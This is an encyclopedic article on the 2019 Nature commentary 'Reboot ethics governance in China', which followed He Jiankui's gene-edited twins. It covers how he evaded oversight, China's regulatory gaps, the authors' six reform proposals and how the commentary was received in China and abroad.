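# "Reboot ethics governance in China": the 2019 Nature commentary by Lei Ruipeng and colleagues

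## The gene-edited babies and the state of oversight in China, to early 2019

Four Chinese bioethicists, Lei Ruipeng, Zhai Xiaomei, Zhu Wei and Qiu Renzong, published the comment "Reboot ethics governance in China" in the journal *Nature* on 9 May 2019. Ethics governance means the laws, review bodies, monitoring, penalties and training meant to keep research ethical. The four wrote after a researcher in Shenzhen announced the birth of the world's first gene-edited children, which they blamed on weak oversight and a research culture that prized quick success. In *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, Zou, Li and Tao (2025) place the comment among the early responses to the affair. Another early response, also in *Nature*, was a call by prominent geneticists for a moratorium on heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or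 embryos so that the change can pass to later generations.

### The experiment

He Jiankui (He is the family name) was an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen and owned several biotechnology companies. On 25 November 2018, after a journalist had found documents about his trial in a public registry, he announced on YouTube that twin girls, Lulu and Nana, had been born from embryos his team had edited. Three days later, at a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong, he disclosed another pregnancy.

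His team used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool in which a short strand of RNA guides a cutting protein to a chosen place in the DNA. The cell then repairs the cut, either by rejoining the ends, often losing or adding a few DNA letters, or by making a precise repair that researchers can use to write in a specific change. The team targeted CCR5, the gene for a protein on immune cells that HIV uses to infect them. Some people naturally carry a version of CCR5 that lacks 32 letters, which can protect them against HIV. In each couple, the man had HIV and the woman did not. The team injected the editing components into the egg together with the sperm, grew the embryos for five or six days, sequenced a few cells from each, and planned to transfer one or two to the womb.

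Neither Lulu nor Nana had the natural CCR5 variant, a 32-letter deletion. Nana had one extra letter in one copy of the gene and four missing letters in the other, changes that probably disable the protein. Lulu had lost 15 letters from one copy only. According to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*, this removes five amino acids from the protein, with unknown effect. The paper also points out that the team could have frozen the embryos and tested the same changes in other cells first. *Gene-edited babies*, a review of the Hong Kong presentation, found no sign of experiments designed to produce the 32-letter deletion and concluded that He Jiankui had not intended to make it.

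The medical case would have been weak even if the editing had worked. Doctors can prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm before in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) notes that the team did this. The editing could add only resistance to infection later in life, and it carried risks that nobody could estimate. Chen and colleagues also report unintended changes elsewhere in the girls' genomes.

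### The route past oversight

On 21 January 2019 investigators from Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, released preliminary findings, which Xinhua reported in *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019). According to the findings, He Jiankui began to assemble a team in June 2016, including some members from overseas, and raised the money himself. An ethics committee in a hospital or institute (elsewhere often called an institutional review board) must approve research on people before it starts. He Jiankui used a fake certificate of approval to recruit eight couples between March 2017 and November 2018.

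Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so a blood test would have disqualified the husbands. He Jiankui had other people give blood in the volunteers' place. His researchers then edited the embryos and implanted them. Two women became pregnant, one couple withdrew, and the other five couples did not conceive. *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019), a fuller account from the National Health Commission, China's health ministry, adds that he had others forge the ethics papers. The university ended his contract on the day the findings were announced.

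The forgery and the stand-ins suggest that he expected some checks to work. But the checks relied on documents and samples that a determined applicant could fake. Joy Zhang and Lei Ruipeng (2023), in *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?*, describe how he bypassed four institutions and blame a fragmented system in which institutions often know little about what the others are doing.

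The finding on money is hard to reconcile with two other documents. *Informed Consent*, the form his team drew up for the women, and his application to the trial registry both name the Southern University of Science and Technology as the source of funds. The university denied any knowledge of the work. False entries in both documents would be consistent with the rest of his conduct, but the published findings did not address the discrepancy.

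The form reads more like a commercial contract than a medical document, a comparison that Joy Zhang and Lei also draw. It introduces the study as an "AIDS vaccine development project", although it explains gene editing soon after. It mentions unintended mutations mainly to disclaim responsibility for them. Volunteers had to treat the procedure as a trade secret and get permission before speaking publicly about the project or its results, or face damages. The team gained the right to publish photographs of the baby.

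The team agreed to cover costs of up to 280,000 yuan (about $40,000) per couple. Milne and Middleton, in *"Informed Consent" to edit embryos*, compare this with the usual price of 20,000 to 30,000 yuan for a cycle of IVF in China. A woman could withdraw freely before the embryo transfer. If she withdrew between the transfer and the 28th day after birth, for reasons the form did not excuse, the couple had to repay everything the team had spent on them. If they failed to pay within ten days, they owed a further 100,000 yuan. Milne and Middleton point out that international standards give research subjects the right to withdraw at any time without penalty. The debt seems a more serious defect than the amount offered, because it applied when the women had most reason to reconsider.

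Caixin's *Researcher Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* (2018) reports that He Jiankui applied to China's clinical trial registry only weeks before the news broke, although the registry required an entry before the first participant was recruited. On 8 November 2018 the registry told him that the trial did not meet its requirements. Its staff questioned the ethics review, consent process, design and funding, and he had not answered by 28 November. Joy Zhang and Lei state that no authority reviewed the information he submitted. The two accounts are compatible if the registry's staff checked the application for completeness and no regulator looked at it. China distinguishes registration, in which an authority must review and approve an entry, from recording (*bei-an*), which only files it. The registry's query came too late in either case, because by He Jiankui's own account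 the twins were born in early November.

### Rules without penalties

Xinhua's report described the editing of embryos for reproduction as "explicitly banned", but Chen and colleagues write that China then had no explicit and legally binding rules on interventions in the human genome. Both statements are true, because the ban was in documents of low legal rank.

The Ministry of Health, the predecessor of the National Health Commission, issued measures on assisted reproduction in 2001. They required clinics to have ethics committees and obtain informed consent, and they prohibited surrogacy and the sale of eggs and sperm. In 2003 the ministry issued a more specific guideline on assisted reproduction, which forbade manipulating the genes of human eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction (Liu, 2020, *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*). That year the health and science ministries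 also issued ethical guidelines on embryonic stem cells, which limited research on embryos to the first 14 days and prohibited implanting genetically modified embryos. The health ministry's 2016 measures required medical institutions to submit research on people to an ethics committee. In 2017 the science ministry added safety rules for biotechnology research.

He Jiankui violated several of these texts. In *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, Liao, Ma and Lei (2023) explain that he risked little by doing so because the texts from 2003, 2016 and 2017 were departmental rules or mere normative documents, with little or no binding force and few means of punishment. A departmental rule is issued by a single ministry and ranks below laws passed by the legislature and regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Zou and colleagues add that penalties were often only a warning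 or a notice of criticism, and that a breach of the 2003 stem-cell guidelines led to no specific charge. The 2016 measures did mention civil and criminal liability for harm, but left other laws to define the offence.

Three weeks after the announcement, Caixin's reporter still found it unclear what punishment the violations carried. A court eventually convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine without a licence, an offence not specific to embryos, and sent him to prison. According to Liu, similar conduct could have brought up to ten years in prison in Britain and up to twenty in France.

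Responsibility was also divided among agencies. The health ministry supervised fertility clinics, the science ministry dealt with research policy and biotechnology, and the drug regulator oversaw trials of gene therapy products. Peng, Lv and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China*, found no law from before the affair that dealt directly with editing human embryos, only provisions scattered across various ministries' rules.

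### Too few review boards

In this arrangement most of the practical work fell to the ethics committees, and many institutions had none. The China Association for Science and Technology, the national umbrella body for scientific societies, surveyed 324 institutions in 2018. Zhang Zhihao (2019), in *Ethics reviews need upgrade, experts say*, reported the results in the newspaper China Daily:

| Type of institution | Share with an ethics review body |
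|---|---|
| Medical and health institutions | 87.5% |
| Universities | 17.6% |
| Research institutes | 5.4% |
| Companies | 1% |

He Jiankui worked at a university and ran companies, and ethics committees were rare in both kinds of institution. But the documents he forged purported to come from a hospital in Shenzhen, and committees were common in hospitals, so more committees alone would not have stopped him. Zhai Xiaomei, one of the four authors, told China Daily that many boards consisted of scholars without training in bioethics, who "may not be competent" to judge risky research, a problem the survey did not measure.

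The association also surveyed 12,332 scientists. Nearly 90% considered unethical practices deeply harmful, but fewer than a quarter said they always took research ethics into account when designing a study, and only 5% claimed to know much about ethics guidelines beyond those on academic honesty. These are self-reports, and one would expect scientists to call unethical practices harmful. They have less reason to understate their knowledge of the guidelines, so the 5% figure supports Zhai's case for training.

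### The four authors and their reply to Nie

Zhai was executive director of the bioethics research centre at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences in Beijing. Lei Ruipeng was a professor at the School of the Humanities and the Center for Bioethics of Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, and Zhu Wei was an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. Qiu Renzong was a professor at the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In 2015, a team led by Huang Junjiu at Sun Yat-sen University edited human embryos that could not have developed into children, and many Western scientists objected. Qiu defended the experiment as basic research but held that heritable editing and genetic enhancement should be prohibited.

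The New York Times wrote of an ethical divide between China and the West over Huang's work, and the He Jiankui affair revived the idea. Jing-Bao Nie and Neil Pickering, bioethicists at the University of Otago in New Zealand, rejected the idea in *He Jiankui's Genetic Misadventure, Part 2* (2018). They pointed to the 122 Chinese scientists who had condemned the experiment almost at once, and to a poll of 36,352 readers of the People's Daily website in which about 25% supported it and 38% did not. They attributed the experiment to He Jiankui's personal ambition, "nourished and supported by the Chinese authoritarian nationalistic model of sciences".

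The four Chinese bioethicists answered in February 2019 with *Chinese Bioethicists Respond to the Case of He Jiankui*, on the forum of the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute. They agreed with Nie and Pickering about the supposed divide, but began with the Guangdong inquiry, which they considered inadequate. The investigators had not mentioned that the consent was invalid because of the incomplete information, the secrecy clause and a payment that the four regarded as undue inducement. They also had not asked who had arranged for He Jiankui to promote his DNA-sequencing machine on state television, which might point to a patron in central or local government. The four also raised the possibility of bribery. They presented no evidence of a patron or bribes, only questions, and said they would have to wait for the final results. Even so, their demand to look beyond He was unusually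 direct at a time when the official account was that he had acted on his own.

The four were more permissive about heritable genome editing than several Chinese scientific societies, which had rejected it. They thought it ought to be permissible for preventing genetic disease, since it could spare many people grave inherited conditions. For the time being, they wanted a moratorium on its reproductive use, in China and elsewhere. This position was more permissive than Qiu's in 2015, though in practice both ruled out any such birth for now.

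They then classed He Jiankui's experiment as enhancement, because they counted editing as disease prevention only when the embryo had a defective gene, and his embryos were normal. A reader objected beneath the essay that protection against HIV plainly is disease prevention, and that the relevant issue was whether safer means existed. The objection has force, because the classification depends on the state of the embryo and ignores the purpose of the edit. But the four had a practical reason for the distinction. The risks and benefits of editing a healthy embryo are much harder to assess, and without that assessment the parents cannot give informed consent.

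They also disputed the label "Wild East", arguing that Westerners often took part in rule-breaking in China. In the Golden Rice trial, researchers fed genetically modified rice to Chinese children without their parents' consent, and the main culprit worked at an American university. Several American scientists had known of He Jiankui's plan, and his former supervisor at Rice University was listed as a co-author of the paper about the twins. These cases are good evidence against a purely Chinese explanation, but they do not show that Chinese oversight was sound. Liao and colleagues treat such cases as a sign that weak rules attracted foreign researchers.

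The essay's answer on the political system is less convincing. The four noted that Chinese scientists had landed a spacecraft on the far side of the Moon at about the same time without breaking any rules, and that democratic South Korea had produced Hwang Woo-suk, the stem-cell researcher who fabricated data and obtained eggs unethically. Hwang's case shows that such scandals can happen without an authoritarian state, but the Chinese state's desire for scientific firsts may still have played a part in this one. Chen and colleagues describe central and local government support for He Jiankui, and recall that the People's Daily website first celebrated the twins as a historic breakthrough, then deleted the story.

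The essay's explanation is closer to Nie and Pickering's than its tone suggests. The four blamed an international culture that rewards sensational research and being first, and a Chinese policy that encouraged university scientists to run businesses and share the profits with their universities, without sufficient oversight. They wrote that He Jiankui had been running eight companies. They also criticised hospitals that based promotion on papers in English-language journals, which led doctors to use ghostwriters and firms that fabricate data. This last criticism has little to do with He Jiankui, who was not a physician, and concerns the wider research culture, which the four discussed again in *Nature* three months later.

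## What the commentary argued and proposed, May 2019

The *Nature* comment combined this criticism of research culture with a list of reforms. This account of it relies on published reports, mainly by journalists and by Lei's university. On the day the comment appeared, Cohen wrote in *Chinese bioethicists call for 'reboot' of biomedical regulation* that the four wanted "an overhaul" of how China regulates, monitors and registers biomedical experiments.

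### The diagnosis

Lei and three colleagues began by arguing that researchers in China who could claim to be first, in Asia or in the world, had a disproportionate advantage in peer review, hiring and funding. As a result, they thought, the promise of fame and fortune was replacing "a genuine desire for discovery". They called this attitude *jigong jinli*, which *China Needs Stronger Ethical Safeguards in Biomedicine*, a Scientific American editorial, translates as seeking "quick successes and short-term gains".

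Commercial money made this worse. Wang Quan (2019), in *Nature Publish Commentary on the Ethics Governance of Science and Technology*, a report on the website of Lei's university, mentions the "improper intervention of commercial capital" without giving details. Cohen (2019) reports in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* that He Jiankui set up in Shenzhen with a reported $6 million from a local recruitment programme and called himself a "research-type entrepreneur". In August 2017, while his trial was under way, he asked an American consultant to find investors for a company in "genetic medical tourism", but he backed out before the meetings took place. His publicist said that he kept the embryo work apart from his DNA-sequencing company because he thought it would hurt the business. The prospect of future money seems to have influenced him more than pressure from existing investors.

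The four also criticised hasty clinical use, and not only of embryo editing. They wrote that new devices and methods did not always have solid basic research behind them when they reached patients. Scientific American cites a Wall Street Journal report that other Chinese teams used CRISPR in patients and then lost track of them. The Economist's *The affair of the gene-edited babies rumbles on* describes how unproven stem-cell therapies drew medical tourists to China until the government banned the treatments in 2012. Lei told the magazine that the CRISPR affair had been a "time bomb waiting to explode", and wondered whether there were others.

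Oversight could not contain these pressures. The four described supervision by a collection of ministries as "fragmented and hampered by staff incompetence or resistance". Incompetence and resistance are more serious charges than fragmentation because reorganisation would not fix them, but the reports give no examples of either. The four also objected to people who stressed cultural differences and so overlooked the harm that technology could do. According to Wang Quan, they answered that the experiment had violated traditional medical ethics as well as international norms and Chinese regulations, so an appeal to Chinese tradition could not excuse it.

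Many scientists faced the same incentives, but only one is known to have produced edited children. The gene-editing specialist Kiran Musunuru also told The Economist that scientific culture in general prizes competition and being first. The commentary's diagnosis is most convincing if the incentives explain why somebody would try such an experiment and the weak oversight explains why nobody in China stopped it.

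### Why self-regulation was not enough

The four wrote that self-regulation by scientists was "unlikely to be enough", given their potential conflicts of interest under market pressures (quoted in Wang Xiaodong, 2019, *Bioethics experts call for more oversight*, China Daily). They called top-down regulation, meaning binding rules and penalties set by government, "crucial". He Jiankui had potential conflicts of interest. Chen and colleagues report that two of the companies in which he held shares did genetic testing, that he hid his business interests from the couples he recruited, and that his team declared no competing financial interests in a paper on germline editing.

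He Jiankui's colleagues did not restrain him either. Some objected privately, but this had no consequences for him. Cohen found that He Jiankui's publicist had counted five dozen people outside the study who had known or suspected what he was doing. In January 2018, when the trial had already been running for months, the Stanford physician Matthew Porteus spent at least half an hour telling him why the plan was wrong, and assumed that he had dissuaded him. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised the sequencing company, objected by email and asked not to be "kept in the loop".

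Richard Hynes, who helped write a 2017 report on genome editing for the US National Academies, conceded that self-regulation had failed in this case but still considered it an important addition to government regulation. Lei and colleagues left room for that view, since they wrote only that self-regulation was "unlikely to be enough".

### The six proposals

**Rules and penalties.** "Reboot ethics governance in China" proposed that government departments, with help from scientists and bioethicists, write ethical norms and interim rules for each new biological technology before anyone developed or applied it. Scientific American lists these technologies as gene editing, stem cells, mitochondrial transfer (which replaces the energy-producing parts of an egg), neurotechnologies, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and xenotransplantation (transplanting animal organs into people). Offenders would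 face severe penalties, including disqualification from research.

The existing penalties were light. The Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) notes that the 2001 measures on assisted reproduction capped fines for institutions at 30,000 yuan (about $4,300), roughly a ninth of what He Jiankui's team had agreed to spend on a single couple. Zhai told China Daily that only higher-level legislation could make violators criminally accountable. However, separate rules for seven technologies could reproduce the fragmentation that the four objected to. They wanted the new codes to replace the divided system, and that would require a single authority to keep the codes consistent.

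Under the proposal, scientists would have to pass an ethics review and enter the trial in a national registry before the trial began. Each entry would be public and include the research protocol, the ethics approval, and the names of the researchers and institutions. Reports differ on what the registry would cover. Wang Xiaodong mentions trials of cell technologies, the Scientific American editorial refers to new medical technologies in general, and Qiu spoke of a registry of genome editing in an interview with Cohen. Qiu also wanted the registry to publish the findings of investigations into violations.

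China already had a clinical trial registry, so a second one would add little unless it had the power to refuse a trial. Wang Quan writes that the government should also set up "a strict access system", which probably means that researchers would need permission to run a trial, not that access to the entries would be restricted. If so, the four wanted registration in the strong Chinese sense, which involves approving trials as well as recording them.

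The commentary proposed that the National Health Commission monitor every gene-editing research centre and IVF clinic in the country, public or private. The commission would check how trials were progressing, whether they had passed ethics review and whether participants had given informed consent. All staff would be trained in research and clinical ethics.

The choice of the commission is surprising given the complaint about ministries, but Qiu's interview with Cohen may explain it. Qiu said he knew senior officials at the commission, considered them honest, and had often seen them accept bioethicists' suggestions on draft regulations. But he was describing people who write rules in Beijing. Nationwide monitoring would depend on local inspectors, whom he did not discuss.

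"Reboot ethics governance in China" proposed that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences send research institutions the rules on emerging technologies, proper consent procedures and news of scientific developments. The academies would also inform people considering joining a trial. Wang Quan adds that this would help researchers to recognise illegal conduct in time. The proposal addresses the ignorance of ethics guidelines that the 2018 survey found among scientists.

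Lei and colleagues proposed that the government support universities and research institutes in teaching bioethics and professional conduct to students and working researchers. They wanted the teaching to extend to science journalists and to journalism teachers and students. The reports give no reason for including journalists, but state media had promoted He Jiankui's sequencing machine and at first celebrated the twins.

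The four regarded ending prejudice against disabled people as a necessary condition for allowing gene editing to develop. They asked the government to act against discrimination, especially discrimination against people whom a few scholars classed as "dysgenic", meaning that their heredity supposedly harms the population. They also urged China to confront "eugenic thinking", the idea that a society should improve its population by influencing who is born. Anyone who edits embryos must decide which traits to remove. If the people who write the rules see disabled people as inferior or as a burden, they will find more traits to remove, and parents may come under pressure to agree.

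Lei and colleagues attributed eugenic thinking to "a small proportion of Chinese scholars". This seems too mild. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, the Chinese state itself promoted "superior birth and child rearing" from the early 1980s, and officials introduced eugenic policies to raise "population quality".

A similar argument applies to HIV, although the reports mention only disability. He Jiankui said he wanted to spare children the stigma their fathers had suffered. Mello replied that the treatment itself added to fear and stigma. The rule barring people with HIV from assisted reproduction probably helped He Jiankui, since it left couples who wanted IVF with few other options.

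### Further requests

Lei and colleagues also wanted the State Council, China's cabinet, to govern scientific research in place of the separate ministries. The State Council could settle disputes between ministries and issue regulations that outrank theirs. It would still have needed a ministry or local governments to inspect laboratories.

Lei and colleagues asked for a more extensive inquiry into the affair. Qiu told Cohen there was no sign of a second investigation. He wanted investigators to look at officials, collaborators in China and the United States, and the staff of the IVF clinics, because He Jiankui "could not be the only person responsible". When Cohen pointed out that the commentary had not asked for a public report, Qiu replied that of course the findings should be public. Zhai said the same to China Daily.

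There were grounds for a wider inquiry. Williams, in *CRISPR Babies Trial May Have Been Government Funded*, describes documents, first reported by the news site STAT, in which He Jiankui claimed that the experiment had government funding. Cohen later obtained a text message in which He Jiankui wrote that he had discussed the timing of the announcement with a "mayor". Two people close to He Jiankui said this was a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district, who did not answer Cohen's questions. He Jiankui's statements are weak evidence of official support because he also made false ones, but an investigator could check them.

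The four proposed that a committee of internationally renowned gene-editing experts assess He Jiankui's data on the twins, and they offered a plan for monitoring the girls' health for life. Outsiders had seen little of the data. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) reports that, according to one insider, the authorities seized his laboratory and data in December 2018. A year later, no one had announced an independent blood test to confirm the edits.

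The National Health Commission reported that Guangdong had promised medical observation and regular visits, but the announcement gave no duration for these. He Jiankui had planned 18 years of monitoring in his own manuscript. Lifelong monitoring would cover illnesses that appear late and the years in which the girls might have children. It would also make them lifelong research subjects without their consent, and some people think they should be left alone.

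### A separate essay on the reasoning

In the summer of 2019 Zhai, Lei and Qiu, this time without Zhu, published *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, an American policy journal. It explains more of the thinking behind such reforms than the *Nature* comment does.

The three objected that regulators treated gene editing like a conventional, well-understood technology. Its effects can pass to future generations, and researchers may be unable to establish them even after the experiment. If the twins never catch HIV, for example, nobody will be certain that the editing protected them. This uncertainty also undermines the parents' consent, as the three had argued in February. They therefore rejected the "proactionary principle", a permissive approach to experiments with new technology, in favour of *lunli xianxing*, or ethically thinking ahead, which requires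 ethical inquiry and provisional regulations before a new technology is used. They acknowledged that it is hard to write good rules for something regulators do not yet understand, and proposed revising the rules as knowledge grew.

They also wanted researchers to submit every project in these fields to three ethics committees, one at the institution, one at provincial or municipal level, and one national. The case for outside review is strong. Zou and colleagues cite a Chinese professor's observation that members of institutional committees often hold other posts in the same institution and serve without training, while the higher committees only gave advice on policy. But three reviews for every project would be slow, and the commentary does not exempt low-risk work.

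Lei and colleagues recommended that scientists publish early and negative results. He Jiankui had never published his animal experiments, and they believed that if he had, "we would have known to keep an eye on" him. The evidence for this is doubtful. In January 2017, He Jiankui described his work on mice, monkeys and nonviable human embryos at a meeting in California. The CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna, who was there, told Cohen that she had "no inkling" he planned to use it clinically, partly because other Chinese groups had already reported similar work on embryos. Publication would have exposed his methods to criticism but might not have revealed his plans.

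In *Issues in Science and Technology*, the three again denied that there was a cultural divide and noted that Chinese scholars had helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They also added medical artificial intelligence to the technologies that need scrutiny, because predictions from data grouped by race, gender or income can incorporate prejudice. The list *Scientific American* took from the *Nature* comment does not include AI.

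### Testing the proposals against He Jiankui's conduct

The following comparison is analysis and not part of the commentary. It goes through the steps He Jiankui took, in order, and examines which proposal would have caught each one.

He Jiankui first needed ethics approval. His application to a private hospital in Shenzhen, dated 7 March 2017, had seven signatures. Cohen found that the committee's chair was a hospital administrator who had once been a director of He Jiankui's sequencing company. The hospital said that the committee had never met and that the signatures were probably forged. South China Morning Post's *China's gene-editing 'Frankenstein' jailed for three years in modified baby case* reports that the court that convicted He Jiankui also found that he had forged review documents. But Larson (2018) reports in *Gene-editing Chinese scientist kept much of his work secret* that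 the chair had told the Associated Press, a month before the scandal, that the committee had advised He Jiankui.

A registry that only collected certificates would have accepted this one. A telephone call to the hospital might have exposed a forgery, but not a genuine approval from a committee with a conflict of interest. The provincial and national reviews in the summer essay would have dealt with either case, because any competent outside reviewer would have known that the rules forbade implanting edited embryos. But they would have worked only if a clinic had to see all three approvals before treating anyone, since otherwise He Jiankui could have skipped them. The hospital's committee had also failed to register with the city's health authority, as the 2016 measures required. South China Morning Post's *Chinese city where 'Frankenstein' scientist He Jiankui produced gene-edited twins reviews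 rules* reports that officials discovered this during their investigation, and that the penalty for such a breach was a warning or a fine.

He Jiankui recruited couples before entering the trial in the existing registry, against its rules. A new registry with the same rule would also have failed unless clinics had to refuse unregistered trials. Monitoring had a better chance of working, because an inspector who read the consent form would have found the secrecy clause and the debt that couples would owe for withdrawing late. The couples could have learned through the information channel that the experiment was illegal, provided that they knew to ask. Informing the AIDS organisation in Beijing that helped to recruit them might have been more useful.

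No inspection of paperwork would have caught the swapped blood samples, because the results were genuine but came from the wrong donors. Inspectors would have had to check identities when staff drew the blood, or test the husbands again.

Qin Jinzhou, an embryologist later convicted along with He Jiankui, told Larson that some medical staff in the clinic believed they were assisting with ordinary IVF plus genome mapping. The court also found that doctors had unknowingly implanted the edited embryos. Ethics training would have made little difference to doctors who had been deceived. An unannounced visit to the embryology laboratory might have done more, because the editing took place there. The Library of Congress explains that only specially approved institutions could perform IVF, so the authorities knew where to look. But inspectors would have needed the expertise to recognise gene editing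 and the power to stop an embryo transfer.

Education would probably not have changed He Jiankui's mind. In July 2017, a month after his first consent meeting, he ended a talk with the case of Jesse Gelsinger, who died in a gene therapy trial, and warned that one failure could kill the whole field. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist who tried to dissuade him, thought He's training had given him little foundation for ethical reasoning, but He had heard the objections and went ahead anyway. Better education might have made his colleagues more willing to act, but they would also have needed somewhere to report him, and the information channel, as the reports describe it, only sends information out.

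A journalist exposed He Jiankui after reading his entry in the existing registry. According to MIT Technology Review, he posted his trial there in November 2018 because *Nature* required registration before he could submit his paper. This supports Qiu's demand for a registry that anyone can read. It also suggests that journals could make registration more effective by refusing papers on trials that were registered late.

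Severe penalties are the only proposal that could have stopped the experiment without anyone detecting it. He Jiankui always meant to announce the births, so he presumably expected approval or a punishment he could bear. The threat of prison or exclusion from research might have deterred him, although he had already ignored a friend's warning that he was risking his career. It would more likely have deterred the embryologists he needed, who had less fame to gain.

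## How it was received in China and abroad, 2019 to 2020

Foreign bioethicists praised the comment mainly for its frankness. Alta Charo of the University of Wisconsin told Cohen, who covered it for the journal *Science*, that it was "rather remarkable that they published this in such a prominent place". Arthur Caplan of New York University called the four "courageous" and said they were raising matters that others in China had not. In the remarks Cohen quoted, neither discussed whether the proposals would work. Charo and Zhai, one of the four authors, both sat on the World Health Organization's expert committee on human genome editing.

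Caplan may have overstated how far the four stood apart from their colleagues. Au (區, 2019), the director of the bioethics centre at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, had already discussed their February essay in a Hong Kong newspaper column, *科研與生命倫理的「國情」* (roughly, "'National conditions' in research and bioethics"). Au thought the essay, including its questions about official backing for He Jiankui, represented the mainstream view among Chinese bioethicists. If so, the four were unusual mainly in saying such things in English and, by May, in one of the world's best-known journals.

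The editors of Scientific American credited the four with "extraordinary clarity and forthrightness". They listed with evident approval the calls for clear codes of conduct, stringent penalties, a trial registry, ethics education and an end to discrimination against disabled people. They also used the comment to support a broader case against China. They wrote that the experiment was "by no means an outlier", and mentioned animal research towards head transplants and accusations that organs had been forcibly removed from members of religious minorities. Forced organ removal is a different kind of abuse, which a trial registry or training for researchers would do little to prevent.

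The editors wrote that China "stands out" for rushing into ethically difficult research. This was close to the "Wild East" label that the four had rejected in February. But the editors did not treat weak oversight as unique to China. They pointed out that the United States produced its own guidelines for research on people, the Belmont Report of 1978, only after the Tuskegee study, in which researchers followed untreated black men with syphilis for 40 years without clearly telling them they had the disease.

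### Qiu's interview with *Science*

Cohen also questioned Qiu by email about the official inquiry. Besides the demands for a second investigation and a public report, the exchange shows that the authors were close to the government but had learned little from it. Immediately after the news broke, the National Health Commission asked Zhai to go to Shenzhen with some of its officials, but she had to attend the Hong Kong summit. Government think tanks twice invited Qiu to advise on the case.

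Cohen asked whether an inquiry led by a government agency would report openly if officials or state-funded institutions had supported the experiment. Qiu replied that he was "not in a position to answer this question", but complained that nobody had disclosed who the investigators were, what procedures they had followed or what they had found. He favoured teams of independent experts, and doubted that anyone could prevent similar incidents before knowing exactly what had happened.

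Qiu did not believe that the government as a whole was involved, but he could not rule out that officials in some departments were. The people he vouched for worked at the national commission, so his trust in them gave no assurance about the Guangdong health authorities, who had run the inquiry. When Cohen asked whether an independent investigation was possible in China, Qiu said he thought it was, "if China realizes the gravity of the matter".

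### Coverage in China

China Daily, the state-run English-language newspaper, reported on the commentary on 11 May 2019. Wang Xiaodong's article quoted the commentary's warning about "reckless human experimentation" and included most of its practical proposals. Zhai said one reason for publishing in *Nature* was to show that the government and China's ethics scholars were determined to improve ethical compliance.

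Her explanation is hard to reconcile with a commentary that accused ministry staff of incompetence and resistance. She may have been sincere, since the National Health Commission had issued stricter draft rules in February. Her explanation may also have made the criticism easier for officials to accept.

In the same article, Zhai called for higher-level legislation and for the authorities to publish the penalties given to "all involved", which implied that He Jiankui was not the only person at fault.

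Lei's university celebrated the comment in a report on its website, in which Wang Quan described it as the first policy commentary in *Nature* from the humanities in China and "a milestone" for the liberal arts at the university. This was praise for being first, which the comment had said the system rewards excessively. Still, the report linked to a Chinese translation, so Chinese readers could find the full argument.

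The three accounts differ most where the comment criticised officials or the research system:

| Subject | Cohen in *Science* | Wang Xiaodong in China Daily | Wang Quan for the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research culture | Researchers increasingly seek fame and fortune | Only He Jiankui's pursuit of fame and profit, as described by investigators | "A few scientists" seek quick success because of an improper reward system |
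| Oversight by ministries | Fragmented, with incompetent or resistant staff | Rules from various departments do not deter | "Weak and fragmented", with no mention of staff |
| State Council to govern research | Included | Omitted | Omitted |
| More extensive inquiry | Included, with internationally renowned experts to assess the data | Only Zhai's wish that further results be public | Omitted |
| Ethics education | Omitted | Included | Included |

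Any short news article leaves things out, and Cohen's did too, but China Daily's omissions were mainly criticisms of Chinese institutions. It reported that the four wanted stricter supervision, but not that they blamed the way China rewards its scientists or thought the ministries unfit for the task. Much of the article described reforms that the government was already preparing, which made the four look like supporters of official policy, as they were on several points. The university's report kept more of the criticism, although it presented a general fault in research culture as the conduct of a few people.

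### Two responses to the summer essay

In autumn 2019, the *Forum* letters section of *Issues in Science and Technology* carried two responses to the essay that Zhai, Lei and Qiu had published in the journal that summer, but neither dealt with the *Nature* comment.

Ruth Macklin, a bioethicist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, agreed that self-regulation by researchers was insufficient. The three wanted to include "public stakeholders" in oversight but had not explained whether that meant ordinary citizens, who Macklin thought should be included. She asked how to choose them, how much science they needed to know, and whether they should sit on a permanent commission or on a new committee for each technology. From her own experience on such bodies, she was confident that committed members of the public could learn enough to be useful.

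Macklin added that members of the public can have conflicts of interest too. Patient organisations in North America, for example, often take money from drug companies. She considered disclosure inadequate and wanted to exclude anyone with a conflict. For rare diseases, this rule could exclude the patients who know most about a treatment, since they may belong to an organisation that its manufacturer funds.

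In the second, less friendly response, Yan Ping of Dalian University of Technology and Carl Mitcham of Renmin University of China called the essay "a narrow, elite view" of the affair. They pointed to Chinese scholars outside biomedicine, such as the philosopher Duan Weiwen, who had argued that the affair revealed weaknesses in bioethics itself. They also described a lively online debate, in which some users of the microblogging platform Weibo attacked or defended the scientists and others criticised or supported the government. They suggested that participation in the debate had been broader in China than abroad, and in a 2020 paper they repeated that many English-language reports had missed this involvement.

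They were right that three bioethicists could not speak for the country. Their evidence that the debate was broad is weaker, because they quoted a handful of posts and gave no figures for how common each opinion was. In one post, a user asked why nothing more had come out of the investigation. Qiu had made the same complaint to Cohen, so at least some of the public agreed with the elite on this point.

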